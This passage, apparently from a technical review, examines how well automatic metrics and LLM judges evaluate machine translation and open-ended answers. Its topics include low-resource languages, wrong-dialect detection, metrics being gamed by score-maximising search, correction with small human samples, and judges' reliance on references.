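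Adding medical ratings to the training data did help. COMET's correlation rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of them and to 0.328 with 6,000. Dušek and colleagues had also found that a small number of ratings could help with an unfamiliar system. But the added medical ratings came from the same contest and annotation project as the test ratings, with only two to four annotators per language pair, so COMET may have learned some of those annotators' habits as well as how to judge medical translation.

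Training on ratings does not explain every drop. GEMBA, which prompted OpenAI models available at the time instead of training on ratings, fell from 0.222 to 0.173 without references, and a version with references fell from 0.280 to 0.159. The training data for these models are not public and may include WMT data.

More recent work also finds that the best metric varies with the kind of text. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) trained models on WMT ratings from 2021 to 2024 to combine several metrics. They sorted source sentences into six groups by meaning, and the groups differed mainly in length and domain. The combinations relied most on BLEU for very short e-commerce and social media text, on MetricX-24 for news, and on COMET for long literary passages.

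Yet training a separate combination for each group did not improve the best type of model, a small neural network. On the 2025 data, it scored 0.576 for segments and 0.782 for systems with the groups, and 0.576 and 0.784 without them. The groups also gave no consistent gain on unseen language pairs. Knowing that a metric suits a domain is therefore of limited use, at least when several metrics are already available.

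### Languages with few ratings

For some languages, metrics have no ratings to learn from. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Scalar Scores* that nobody had published segment ratings for translation from English to Malayalam, a language of southern India, before they collected 5,000. Three annotators scored each translation and wrote short remarks on its errors. In one example, the source says that train passengers will pay more "to travel AC and first class". The translation is natural Malayalam but says only that ticket prices will rise a little.

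After training on 4,000 of these translations, models with at most 4 billion parameters outperformed larger language models and the leading trained metrics. However, the prompt with remarks includes the annotators' comments on the translation, which a developer scoring new text would not have.

Metrics do even worse on African languages. Lavie and colleagues describe a test with nearly 12,800 human ratings for 11 language pairs. Most metrics had Spearman correlations with the ratings below 0.4, and the correlations were around 0.1 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. MetricX-25 did only about as well as chrF, a simple character-matching metric.

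Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and Italian both lacked references at WMT in 2025, so the same reference-free metrics can be compared on them:

| Metric | Italian: systems | Italian: segments | Maasai: systems | Maasai: segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA | 0.847 | 0.535 | 0.682 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.836 | 0.283 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.840 | 0.450 | 0.610 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | 0.710 | 0.539 | 0.479 | 0.489 |
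| COMETKiwi22 | 0.612 | 0.482 | 0.422 | 0.489 |

Uninformative scores would get about 0.5 when used to rank systems, so the two trained metrics were of no use in Maasai. The LLM judges kept some of their ability.

The segment scores for Maasai may overstate how well the metrics work, because many of them scored the same 0.489. The evaluation sets the threshold for ties to suit each metric, so a metric with no useful information scores best when every pair counts as a tie. It then agrees with people whenever they also gave a tie, so the repeated 0.489 must be roughly the share of pairs that people tied. Annotators often marked entire Maasai segments as errors, which would produce many identical low scores. Claude 4's frequent ties, which hurt it in Italian, helped it in Maasai.

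Judges have improved since then, but the evidence for the smallest languages is indirect. The eight language pairs that WMT prioritised in 2026 include English to Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. The best judges ranked systems well on average over these pairs, but they could still have done poorly on one of them.

### Translations in the wrong language, dialect or script

At WMT 2025, some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. They still reached the human evaluation because the automatic metrics used to select systems had not revealed a serious problem. Lavie and colleagues therefore tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100.

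For each metric and language, they chose the cut-off score that gave the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 translations are catastrophic, and a metric flags 50, 30 of them catastrophic. Precision is 30/50 = 0.60, recall is 30/40 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Flagging all 1,000 gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.04, for an F1 of 0.08.

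The table shows F1 in percent, followed by agreement with human rankings of the systems. The second human annotator's scores went through the same detection test as the metrics' scores. The source-only probe never receives the translation, so its results show what a metric can achieve without judging translations.

| Rater | F1, Arabic | F1, Bhojpuri | F1, Serbian | Systems, Arabic | Systems, Bhojpuri | Systems, Serbian |
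|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 78 | 86 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 0.868 | 0.777 | 0.888 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 0.729 | 0.774 | 0.877 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 0.140 | 0.473 | 0.736 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | 77 | 45 | 51 | 0.338 | 0.661 | 0.793 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| Source-only probe | 76 | 18 | 8 | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.362 |

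A metric can get a high F1 without being able to tell catastrophic translations from the rest. The source-only probe reaches 76% for Arabic, which is what flagging every translation would give if about 61% of them were catastrophic. Nineteen of the 45 metrics scored exactly 76%. Claude 4's 77% is therefore almost no evidence that it can detect catastrophic translations in Arabic, although its 73% for Serbian is a good result. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because the cut-offs were chosen using the human scores they were meant to predict.

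COMETKiwi22's 84% for Arabic is stranger. Its agreement on Arabic systems was 0.140, so it ranked them almost backwards, probably because it scored fluent Standard Arabic above Egyptian. Such a metric should be bad at finding the worst translations. One possible explanation is that the search for the best cut-off could also flag everything above the cut-off, not just everything below it. A metric that consistently gave the wrong dialect higher scores would then appear to detect bad translations well.

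The same may have happened with Bhojpuri. Polyic-3, a trained metric, had the highest F1 there, 67%, but its agreement on systems was only 0.464. GPT-4.1 ranked the systems far better but had an F1 of 39%. The Serbian results are easier to trust because every metric in the table except the source-only probe ranked those systems reasonably well.

The 17% figure for chrF on Serbian is puzzling. Text in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should score it near zero and detect it easily. Either many of the catastrophic translations had some other fault, or annotators accepted much of the Latin-script output.

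Arabic also shows that a reference does not always correct a trained metric's bias. chrF ranked the systems well when given a reference in Egyptian Arabic. But MetricX-25 scored 0.322 with the reference and 0.338 without it, so it apparently still favored Standard Arabic.

In some languages, people were poor at detecting catastrophic translations. The second annotator's F1 was 46% for Icelandic, 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian, and the best metrics did about as well or slightly better. Very low ratings in those languages may often reflect one annotator's severity, whereas two people can easily agree that a translation is in the wrong dialect or script.

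### Metrics that cannot check the translation

The source-only probe is one of the Sentinel metrics, which are designed to lack information that a proper evaluation needs. If one of them does well, the test may be too easy, or may reward spurious correlates such as those found in summarisation. Sentinel-src uses only the source and Sentinel-cand uses only the output, and both are trained on WMT ratings.

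At WMT in 2025, Sentinel-src got 0.509 for ranking systems, as expected, since every system translates the same sources. Sentinel-cand did better:

| Metric | What it receives | Systems | Segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand | output | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
| COMETKiwi22 | source and output | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |

Sentinel-cand, which cannot check whether a translation preserves the source's meaning, scored higher than COMETKiwi22, a metric designed to do so. It also ranked systems better on 12 of the 16 language pairs. COMETKiwi22's score of 0.505 is therefore not evidence that it compares the translation with the source.

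This does not prove that COMETKiwi22 makes no use of the source. Sentinel-cand was trained on ratings up to 2022, while most of COMETKiwi22's came from 2017 to 2019, and the two start from different language models. COMETKiwi22 was also better at detecting catastrophic Serbian translations, with an F1 of 55% against Sentinel-cand's 32%. Isolating the effect of the source would require comparing the same metric's scores when it is given the right source and a wrong one.

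The result also does not show that the whole test is too easy, since GPT-4.1 averaged 0.669 and MetricX-25 without a reference averaged 0.602, both far above Sentinel-cand. A metric can legitimately have some success by judging the output alone, because systems that write fluently often translate accurately too.

When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that developers might have tuned on metrics, Sentinel-cand's system-level score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any metric, while COMETKiwi22's rose only from 0.526 to 0.551. Such tuning therefore does not explain Sentinel-cand's lead. Developers are unlikely to have tuned a system on Sentinel-cand itself, so it probably rewards the same output features as the metrics they do use.

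Long passages may have put COMETKiwi22 at a disadvantage. The 2025 segments were often whole paragraphs, and both metrics use language models that accept only about 512 tokens. COMETKiwi22 has to fit both the source and the output within that limit, so it may have lost part of a long passage that Sentinel-cand could process in full. But Lavie and colleagues did not compare the two metrics on short and long passages, so this explanation is untested.

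Training on longer text did not solve the problem for RoBERTa-LS, a version of COMET trained on long passages made by joining neighbouring rated sentences. On individual segments, its scores agreed with human ratings less than COMET22's did in all three languages it covered: 0.509 against 0.552 for Czech, 0.435 against 0.493 for Japanese, and 0.432 against 0.496 for Chinese.

Metrics can also misjudge long translations for reasons that have little to do with how much text fits into the model. CoDrift, another set of test cases at WMT in 2025, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores, even though both had the source text as input.

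## Using one generation model to score another

Anyone with a reference-free metric, which scores translations using only the source and the output, can also use it to produce translations by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Deutsch and colleagues argue from this that nobody should use reference-free metrics to measure progress on a task.

### The argument step by step

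1. A translation or summarisation system contains a function θ(source, output) that gives every possible output a number. The system searches for the output with the highest number.
2. A reference-free metric M(source, output) also gives every possible output a number, and it uses the same two inputs.
3. A developer can therefore search for the output with the highest M. The search needs no reference, so it works on new text while the system is in use.
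4. No system can score higher on M than a perfect search for M's highest value. The best system according to the metric is therefore the metric itself plus a search procedure, and it exists before anyone has trained a new system.

With a reference-based metric, the highest-scoring output is usually a copy of the reference, which a system does not have when it translates.

The argument holds even if the metric is good. A bilingual expert who reads the source and rates the translation also assigns a number to each pair, and the translations that the expert would rate highest are presumably excellent. How much the argument matters in practice depends on whether the texts with the highest metric scores are good.

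### A powerful cat

Prism-src, which Brian Thompson and Matt Post introduced in 2020, is the clearest case because its scoring model is a translation model. It scores a translation by the average log-probability of its tokens:

Prism-src = (1/T) · Σ log p(token t | source, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens. Scores are at most 0, and a score closer to 0 means that the model assigns the translation a higher probability.

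Deutsch and colleagues used Prism-src's own model to translate a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover".

| Translation | Written by | Prism-src |
|---|---|---|
| But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover. | a person | −1.6 |
| But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat. | Prism-src's model | −0.4 |

If the logarithms are natural, the model gives the tokens of the wrong translation a geometric mean probability of about 0.67 and those of the right one about 0.20. In another example, a team defends "mit Mann und Maus", an idiom for using every available means. The literal translation, "with man and mouse", scores −0.4, and the human translation scores −4.8. Human translators often depart from the wording of the source, which makes their choices harder for the model to predict.

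### Searching for the highest scores

The three metrics in the study need different kinds of search:

| Metric | Task | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | translation | Build the translation token by token, keeping the most probable partial versions |
| COMET-QE | translation | Have a strong translation system write several candidates and keep the one that scores highest |
| QuestEval | summarisation | Start with an empty summary and keep adding the article sentence that raises the score most |

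Deutsch and colleagues compared the results with the outputs of real systems, using the entries to WMT's 2019 contest and two collections of news summaries, one from 16 systems and the other from 25. The searches produced the highest score on the targeted metric in every language pair and both summary collections. In German-to-English translation, the best real system averaged 0.347 on COMET-QE, while choosing among candidates gave 0.478, 38% higher.

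The same outputs often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics. On one of the two summary collections, the summaries assembled for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with the reference.

People did not rate these outputs, because a fair comparison would have required new ratings of all the other systems too, which was too expensive. The experiment shows that optimising one kind of score does not reliably raise the other. It does not show how good the outputs are, since a text can differ from the reference without being worse. Still, mistakes like the cat are obvious, and such a search can even find nonsense that outscores real grammatical corrections.

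Human-written references also scored surprisingly low. From German to English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the reference, and nearly all the summarisers beat the references on QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards machine output, because the models inside these two metrics learned from similar data to the systems. For summaries, though, some of the low scores may be deserved, because people often prefer machine summaries to the references in news datasets. COMET-QE, whose training data include human ratings of human translations, showed less of the problem.

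### Is the metric only measuring similarity to its own output?

If the metric's model is the best possible system by its own standard, systems that write like it should score well. To test this, Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs of their searches as pseudo-references and scored every real system against them with a reference-based metric. They then correlated these scores with the reference-free ones:

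| Reference-free metric | Compared with the pseudo-reference by | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| QuestEval | QAEval, a question-answering metric | 0.88 |

These are the strongest results for each metric. When BLEURT, a learned metric, replaces BERTScore, the average for Prism-src is 0.86, and the correlation for French to German is only 0.16.

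High correlations do not by themselves prove a bias. If the pseudo-references are decent translations, good systems will resemble them and score well on Prism-src, just as they would with human references. The bias does harm when a system's translation is better than the pseudo-reference. For example, a system that correctly writes "hangover" loses points if the pseudo-reference has "cat".

### How a weaker model can rank stronger ones

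Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, considered why a model that can judge translations reliably shouldn't also be used to translate. One reason is that the model may be too large or too slow for everyday use. Their more interesting answer is that a model can rank other systems correctly even when its own translations are worse than theirs.

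An invented example shows how. Suppose a model gives these scores to translations of "Non parliamo italiano":

| Translation | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We not speak Italian | the scoring model | −0.3 |
| We don't speak Italian | system A | −0.5 |
| I don't speak Spanish | system B | −2.1 |

The model gives its highest score to an ungrammatical translation, but it still correctly ranks A above B. The ranking goes wrong only if a third system writes "We not speak Italian", because the model would rank that system first. Ordinary systems may rarely produce such a sentence, but a system that searches for high scores will often produce one.

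To test their answer on real systems, Agrawal and colleagues rebuilt Prism-src in three sizes and applied it to the WMT 2019 entries in 18 language pairs. They removed outlying systems, then averaged the system-level Pearson correlations with human ratings:

| Metric | Parameters | References | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version | 473 million | none | 0.808 |
| Original size | 900 million | none | 0.858 |
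| Large version | 1.8 billion | none | 0.883 |
| BLEU | – | yes | 0.911 |
| chrF | – | yes | 0.933 |

Larger models made better metrics, and the large version was statistically tied with BLEU, even though its own translations ranked only around the middle of the field by BLEU score for most of the languages checked. Better translation ability still helps, since a model of contest-winning quality reached 0.913 for English to German, compared with 0.730 for the multilingual model of the original size.

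For choosing between two systems, the large version was about as useful as BLEU but more error-prone. Across 885 pairs of systems that people had found significantly different, the outcomes were:

| Metric | Significant and right | Significant and wrong | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Prism-src | 778 (88%) | 61 | 46 |
| BLEU | 768 (87%) | 37 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the scoring model favoured systems whose outputs resembled its own. For each language pair, they identified the systems with the most and least similar outputs. Favouritism would rank the most similar systems too high and the least similar too low, but the model ranked some systems in each group too high and others too low. This may be because its translations were unlike those of most entries, so no system was similar enough to benefit much.

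Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists but did not visibly damage the rankings in that test. The two studies are compatible because Agrawal and colleagues evaluated systems that nobody had designed to score well on Prism-src, while Deutsch and colleagues evaluated outputs they had selected to score well on it.

The reply also weakens as the systems improve. In the 2023 Japanese-to-English data that Gao and colleagues analysed, Prism-src's system-level correlation with human ratings was −0.773, while all 34 other metrics had positive correlations. By then the contest included large language models, which probably translated much better than a model from 2020, so Prism-src may have given their better translations lower scores. Gao and colleagues do not investigate the cause. Even in 2019, the original Prism-src did badly on one language pair, French to German, with a correlation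 of 0.269 compared with BLEU's 0.846.

### Translation systems tuned on metrics in 2025

By 2025, developers were optimising real translation systems for metrics, both in training and when choosing among candidate translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this can inflate scores in their automatic ranking, so the human ranking supersedes it. They averaged three trained metrics and two LLM judges to reduce this effect. But trained metrics tend to agree with one another, and some participants had used GEMBA, the LLM judges' scoring method, as a training reward.

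Two entries for English to Czech show how far the metrics can diverge. Higher is better in every column, so −6.5 beats −7.9:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 |

Laniqo scored higher than Claude 4 on all three trained metrics, but Claude 4 scored far higher with both judges, and the combined ranking had them almost level. Tuning a system on trained metrics would produce this pattern, but the preliminary ranking does not describe how Laniqo's developers built their system.

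The argument that the metric's own model is the best system does not always hold for these judges, which sometimes score another model's translations above their own. GPT-4.1 gave its own Czech translations an average of 89.7 and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.5. Command A gave its own 78.2 and GPT-4.1's 84.2. For Prism-src, writing a translation and searching for a high score are the same calculation, but a judge can give its highest scores to texts that it would not have written. A developer can still search for the text that maximises the judge's score.

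To measure the effect of tuning, Lavie and colleagues recalculated the metrics' system-level agreement with people using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy over 14 language pairs, and the changes come from unrounded scores:

| Metric | References | All systems | Probably untuned systems | Change |
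|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | none | 0.681 | 0.747 | +0.066 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.749 | +0.022 |
| COMET22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| COMETKiwi22 | none | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| GEMBA | none | 0.811 | 0.819 | +0.008 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | none | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| UvA-MT | none | 0.466 | 0.374 | −0.091 |

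Having a reference did not protect a learned metric from tuning. If the lack of a reference were the main weakness, the reference-free metrics should gain most. That was true of MetricX-25, whose reference-free version gained three times as much as the version with a reference, but not of the COMET metrics. COMET22, which uses a reference, gained 0.060, more than twice as much as the reference-free COMETKiwi22 and almost as much as the reference-free MetricX-25.

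Developers can optimise for COMET22 without having the test references. They can use references for other texts during training, or minimum Bayes risk decoding during translation. This method generates many candidates, scores each one using the others as stand-in references, and picks the one with the highest average score. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this method but point out that it only approximates the reference-based score, whereas a developer can compute a reference-free score exactly.

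BLEU, chrF and the strongest judges barely changed. The stability of BLEU and chrF may be due more to how few developers still tune on string matching than to any resistance to tuning. Anyone who had the reference could easily exploit them.

The comparison also has a weakness, because removing the tuned systems changes which kinds of system remain. UvA-MT's loss of 0.091 shows that this can matter. Like Prism-src, UvA-MT scores a translation by its average token probability, here under an adapted version of Gemma 3 12B. The same model also competed as a translator, so it scored its own output. Removing its own translations should have raised its agreement if this were the main problem, but agreement fell further below 0.5, the level expected from uninformative scores. The remaining systems included much larger models, and UvA-MT may have given their translations lower scores where they were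 better than its own, which would be consistent with the argument about pseudo-references.

### Where reference-free scores remain useful

In 2022, when the alternatives to references were weaker, Deutsch and colleagues recommended spending money on references instead of on new reference-free metrics. Since then, models that judge without references have reached the top of WMT's results, and some references have ranked below the systems they were supposed to test. The advice against treating a score as a target has held up better.

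"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" still supports using the scores as diagnostics. Perplexity under a language model, for example, shows how predictable a summary's wording is. It should not guide research on fluency, because the most fluent system by that standard is the language model itself. Reference-free scores can also flag translations that need correction or contain dangerous errors. For this, the metric has to find bad sentences, not decide which of two systems is better.

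A developer can also use a metric to choose among a system's candidate translations, but the metric's score for the chosen translations then no longer measures the improvement fairly. Lavie and colleagues caution against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. A closely related learned metric may not be much better, because the two are likely to share weaknesses.

Scoring without references also allows a larger test set, limited only by the supply of source text. Agrawal and colleagues found that Prism-src's average correlation rose from 0.720 with 100 test segments to 0.807 with 800. Human ratings are still needed to remove the advantage of a system tuned on the metric, because adding more text does not reduce it.

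### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

Suppose a metric gives a system's translations an average score of 80, and nobody has rated them. People then rate a small random sample of further translations by the same system. On this sample, the metric averages 82 and the human ratings average 75. The metric is 7 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the system's quality is

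80 + (75 − 82) = 73

You can also reach 73 by starting from the human average of 75. The metric scores the rated sample 2 points higher than the rest (82 against 80), so the sample is probably a little easier, and you subtract 2.

This is a prediction-powered estimate. Gao and colleagues apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. With a weight λ on the metric, the general form is

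estimate = human average, rated + λ · (metric average, unrated − metric average, rated)

The worked example uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 gives the human average alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because the rated texts are a random sample, so the metric's expected average is the same on both sets, whatever its bias. The expected difference in the brackets is therefore zero, which leaves the expected human rating. If the organisers instead chose the texts on which the systems differed most, the two expected averages could differ and the correction could fail.

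Now add a second system:

| System | Metric, unrated | Metric, rated | Human, rated | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 82 | 75 | 73 |
| B | 79 | 80 | 76 | 75 |

The metric alone puts A ahead by 1 point, but the corrected estimates put B ahead by 2. If A's developers had tuned it on the metric, the human sample would reveal the inflated scores. But tuning can still weaken the relationship between metric scores and human ratings, which makes the method less efficient.

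The correction adds random error of its own, so the weight matters. A metric unrelated to quality would only add noise at λ = 1. To compare two systems on the same texts, let D_h be the difference between their human scores on a text and D_m the difference between their metric scores. With L rated and U unrated texts, the variance of the estimate is

λ² · (1/U + 1/L) · Var(D_m) − (2λ/L) · Cov(D_h, D_m) + Var(D_h)/L

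The last term is the variance of the human-only estimate. The whole expression is smallest when

λ = Cov(D_h, D_m) / [(1 + L/U) · Var(D_m)]

and at this value the variance is lower than with human ratings alone by a fraction r² · U/(L + U), where r is the correlation between D_h and D_m. Suppose there are 100 rated and 900 unrated texts, the human differences have a standard deviation of 20 and the metric differences one of 10, and r is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 × 20 × 10 = 80, so the best λ is 80/(1.11 × 100) = 0.72. The variance falls by 0.16 × 0.9 = 14.4%, which reduces the standard error from 2.00 points to 1.85.

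In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the rated texts, which makes standard tests less reliable in small samples. With 20 rated texts and no real difference between the systems, a standard test at the 5% level gave a false positive in up to 12.3% of simulated trials. Gao and colleagues therefore devised a permutation test, whose false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

They checked the method on six WMT datasets by hiding most of the human ratings and trying to recover the full result. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. Having people rate different source texts for the two systems, rather than the same ones, at least doubled the average variance on the three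 2022 datasets and raised it by 11% to 33% on the others.

### Which metrics save the most human ratings

In the same August 2026 study, Gao and colleagues calculated how many ratings each metric would save at equal precision when unrated text is plentiful. These are the best metrics with and without references, and BLEU for comparison:

| Dataset | Best with references | Saving | Best without | Saving | BLEU's saving |
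|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | COMETKiwi | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | UniTE-src | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET22 | 9.3% | COMETKiwi | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMET | 14.9% | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMET | 9.6% | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | GEMBA | 6.9% | 4.3% |

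Even the largest saving is modest. For English-to-Chinese translation, COMETKiwi would reduce the number of texts that people need to rate from 1,000 to about 814. Metrics that use references did best on four datasets, and metrics without them did best on two. Those two are the only datasets whose human scores came from direct assessment, so the type of rating may explain some of the difference.

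A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still save few ratings. COMETKiwi's system-level correlation on the English–Chinese data was 0.992, but the saving depends on how well the metric predicts differences on individual texts. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, BLEURT-20 had the highest system-level correlation, 0.981, but only the fourth-largest saving, 11.1%. System-level correlation is therefore a poor way to choose a metric for reducing rating costs.

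The calculated savings are averages over pairs of systems. As a check, Gao and colleagues counted how many ratings an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between each pair. Across metrics, the correlation between the number of ratings saved and the calculated saving ranged from 0.859 to 0.989, depending on the dataset. The datasets end in 2024, so they do not include the LLM judges that led WMT's system-level results in 2025.

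## Language models judging open-ended text

A judge can check a translation against its source sentence, but many questions that people ask language models come with nothing comparable. If someone asks how a small town could reduce flooding, one good answer may recommend bigger drains and another may recommend planting trees upstream. The question doesn't contain the facts needed to check either answer. Developers often use another language model to judge which system answers such questions better.

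### From a prompt to a ranking

An LLM judge can give each answer a single score, for example from 1 to 10. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one, or check an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For the flooding question, a rubric might give 3 points for measures that would work, 2 for considering the cost and 1 for clear writing. An answer that meets every criterion except cost gets 4 points out of 6.

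A short prompt for comparing two answers could look like this:

> Here are a question and two answers. Decide which is better, considering accuracy, relevance and depth. Ignore the answers' length and order. Explain your choice briefly, then write A or B, or C for a tie.

It condenses a longer prompt from *TrustJudge* (2025). Because judges often favour an answer for its position, developers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer must win both times to get the win, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

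Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, each answer 100 questions, and a tie counts as half a win:

| Pair | Wins for the first system | Ties | Wins for the second system | First system's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| X and Z | 70 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Y and Z | 55 | 20 | 25 | 65% |

The average win rates are 67.5% for X, 52.5% for Y and 30% for Z, so X ranks first, Y second and Z third. When some pairs of systems have not been compared, an alternative is to fit a strength s to each system so that the chance of X beating Z is s(X) / (s(X) + s(Z)). A 75% win rate for X against Z then means that s(X) is three times s(Z).

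Scoring each answer on its own takes fewer judgements than comparing answers, but it is less informative. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and responses without references. The same judge often gave the same response different scores on different runs. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, since most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

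A common way to separate answers that would otherwise tie is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a judge gives one answer a 0.6 probability of scoring 8 and a 0.4 probability of scoring 9, the average is 8.4. If it gives another answer the same probability of scoring 8 but a 0.4 probability of scoring 7, the average is 7.6. The most likely score is 8 for both, so they would tie without the probabilities.

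### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge can assess clarity without knowing much about the subject, but it needs subject knowledge to check whether an answer is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges fail on questions they cannot answer themselves.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, each with a full reference answer. In one, a company leases telephones for two years starting in April, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The question is how the lease affects the accounts for that calendar year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months from April. Since the company has paid only $3,000, it must record a further $4,875. An answer could explain the accounting rule fluently and still get this number wrong.

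Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, bringing the total to 200. Six models answered every question. Three annotators then checked each of the 1,200 answers and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge received one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, in both orders. The judge worked without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table gives the agreement between judge and experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance:

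| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
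| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions that it could not answer. Human references restored most of the agreement, so someone who knew the solution could grade these answers, and the drop was not simply due to harder questions being harder to grade. A small model with a human reference could also beat a larger one without. On questions that each judge had failed, Qwen 2.5 7B's agreement with the experts was 0.63 with a reference, while GPT-4o's was 0.30 without one.

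A judge's own answer helped when it was right and usually hurt when it was wrong. This is consistent with the judge comparing each answer with its own solution.

Lack of knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because judges tend to favour their own answers. The judges were among the models that had answered the questions, so when a judge had failed a question, some of the pairs would have included its own wrong answer. The study does not separate the two effects.

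All five judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions of this kind, so judging should fail on fewer of them. But developers also use judges to evaluate the newest systems, often on questions that are hard for every current model, including the judge.

### References that are wrong or incomplete

A reference helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, this time having the judges grade one answer at a time. Average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers altered the human references to contain a mistake.

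Checking a machine-written reference therefore brings most of the benefit of writing one from scratch, and it probably takes much less time. Writing and verifying each finance question and its answer took about an hour. Skipping the check is risky, however. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

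A correct reference can also mislead if it omits other valid answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measured this error on factual questions. Of 624 answers, judges with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that were labeled wrong based on the references but that human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

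*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge given only a reference answer did no better than a judge given no help, while a judge given an article containing relevant facts did better. When the judge had both, it appeared to rely on the reference and neglect the article. Comparing two texts of similar length is easier than searching an article for the right passage, but it doesn't help the judge check claims missing from the reference.

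These results are compatible with the large gains in *No Free Labels*. The finance questions had unambiguous answers, so a judge could check "$4,875" against a reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also found that, for school mathematics problems with one correct answer, the most precise check was a program that compared the output with that answer. For the flooding question, a single reference answer would be a poor guide to judging other answers, and a judge needs facts about flooding.

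### What a rubric can settle

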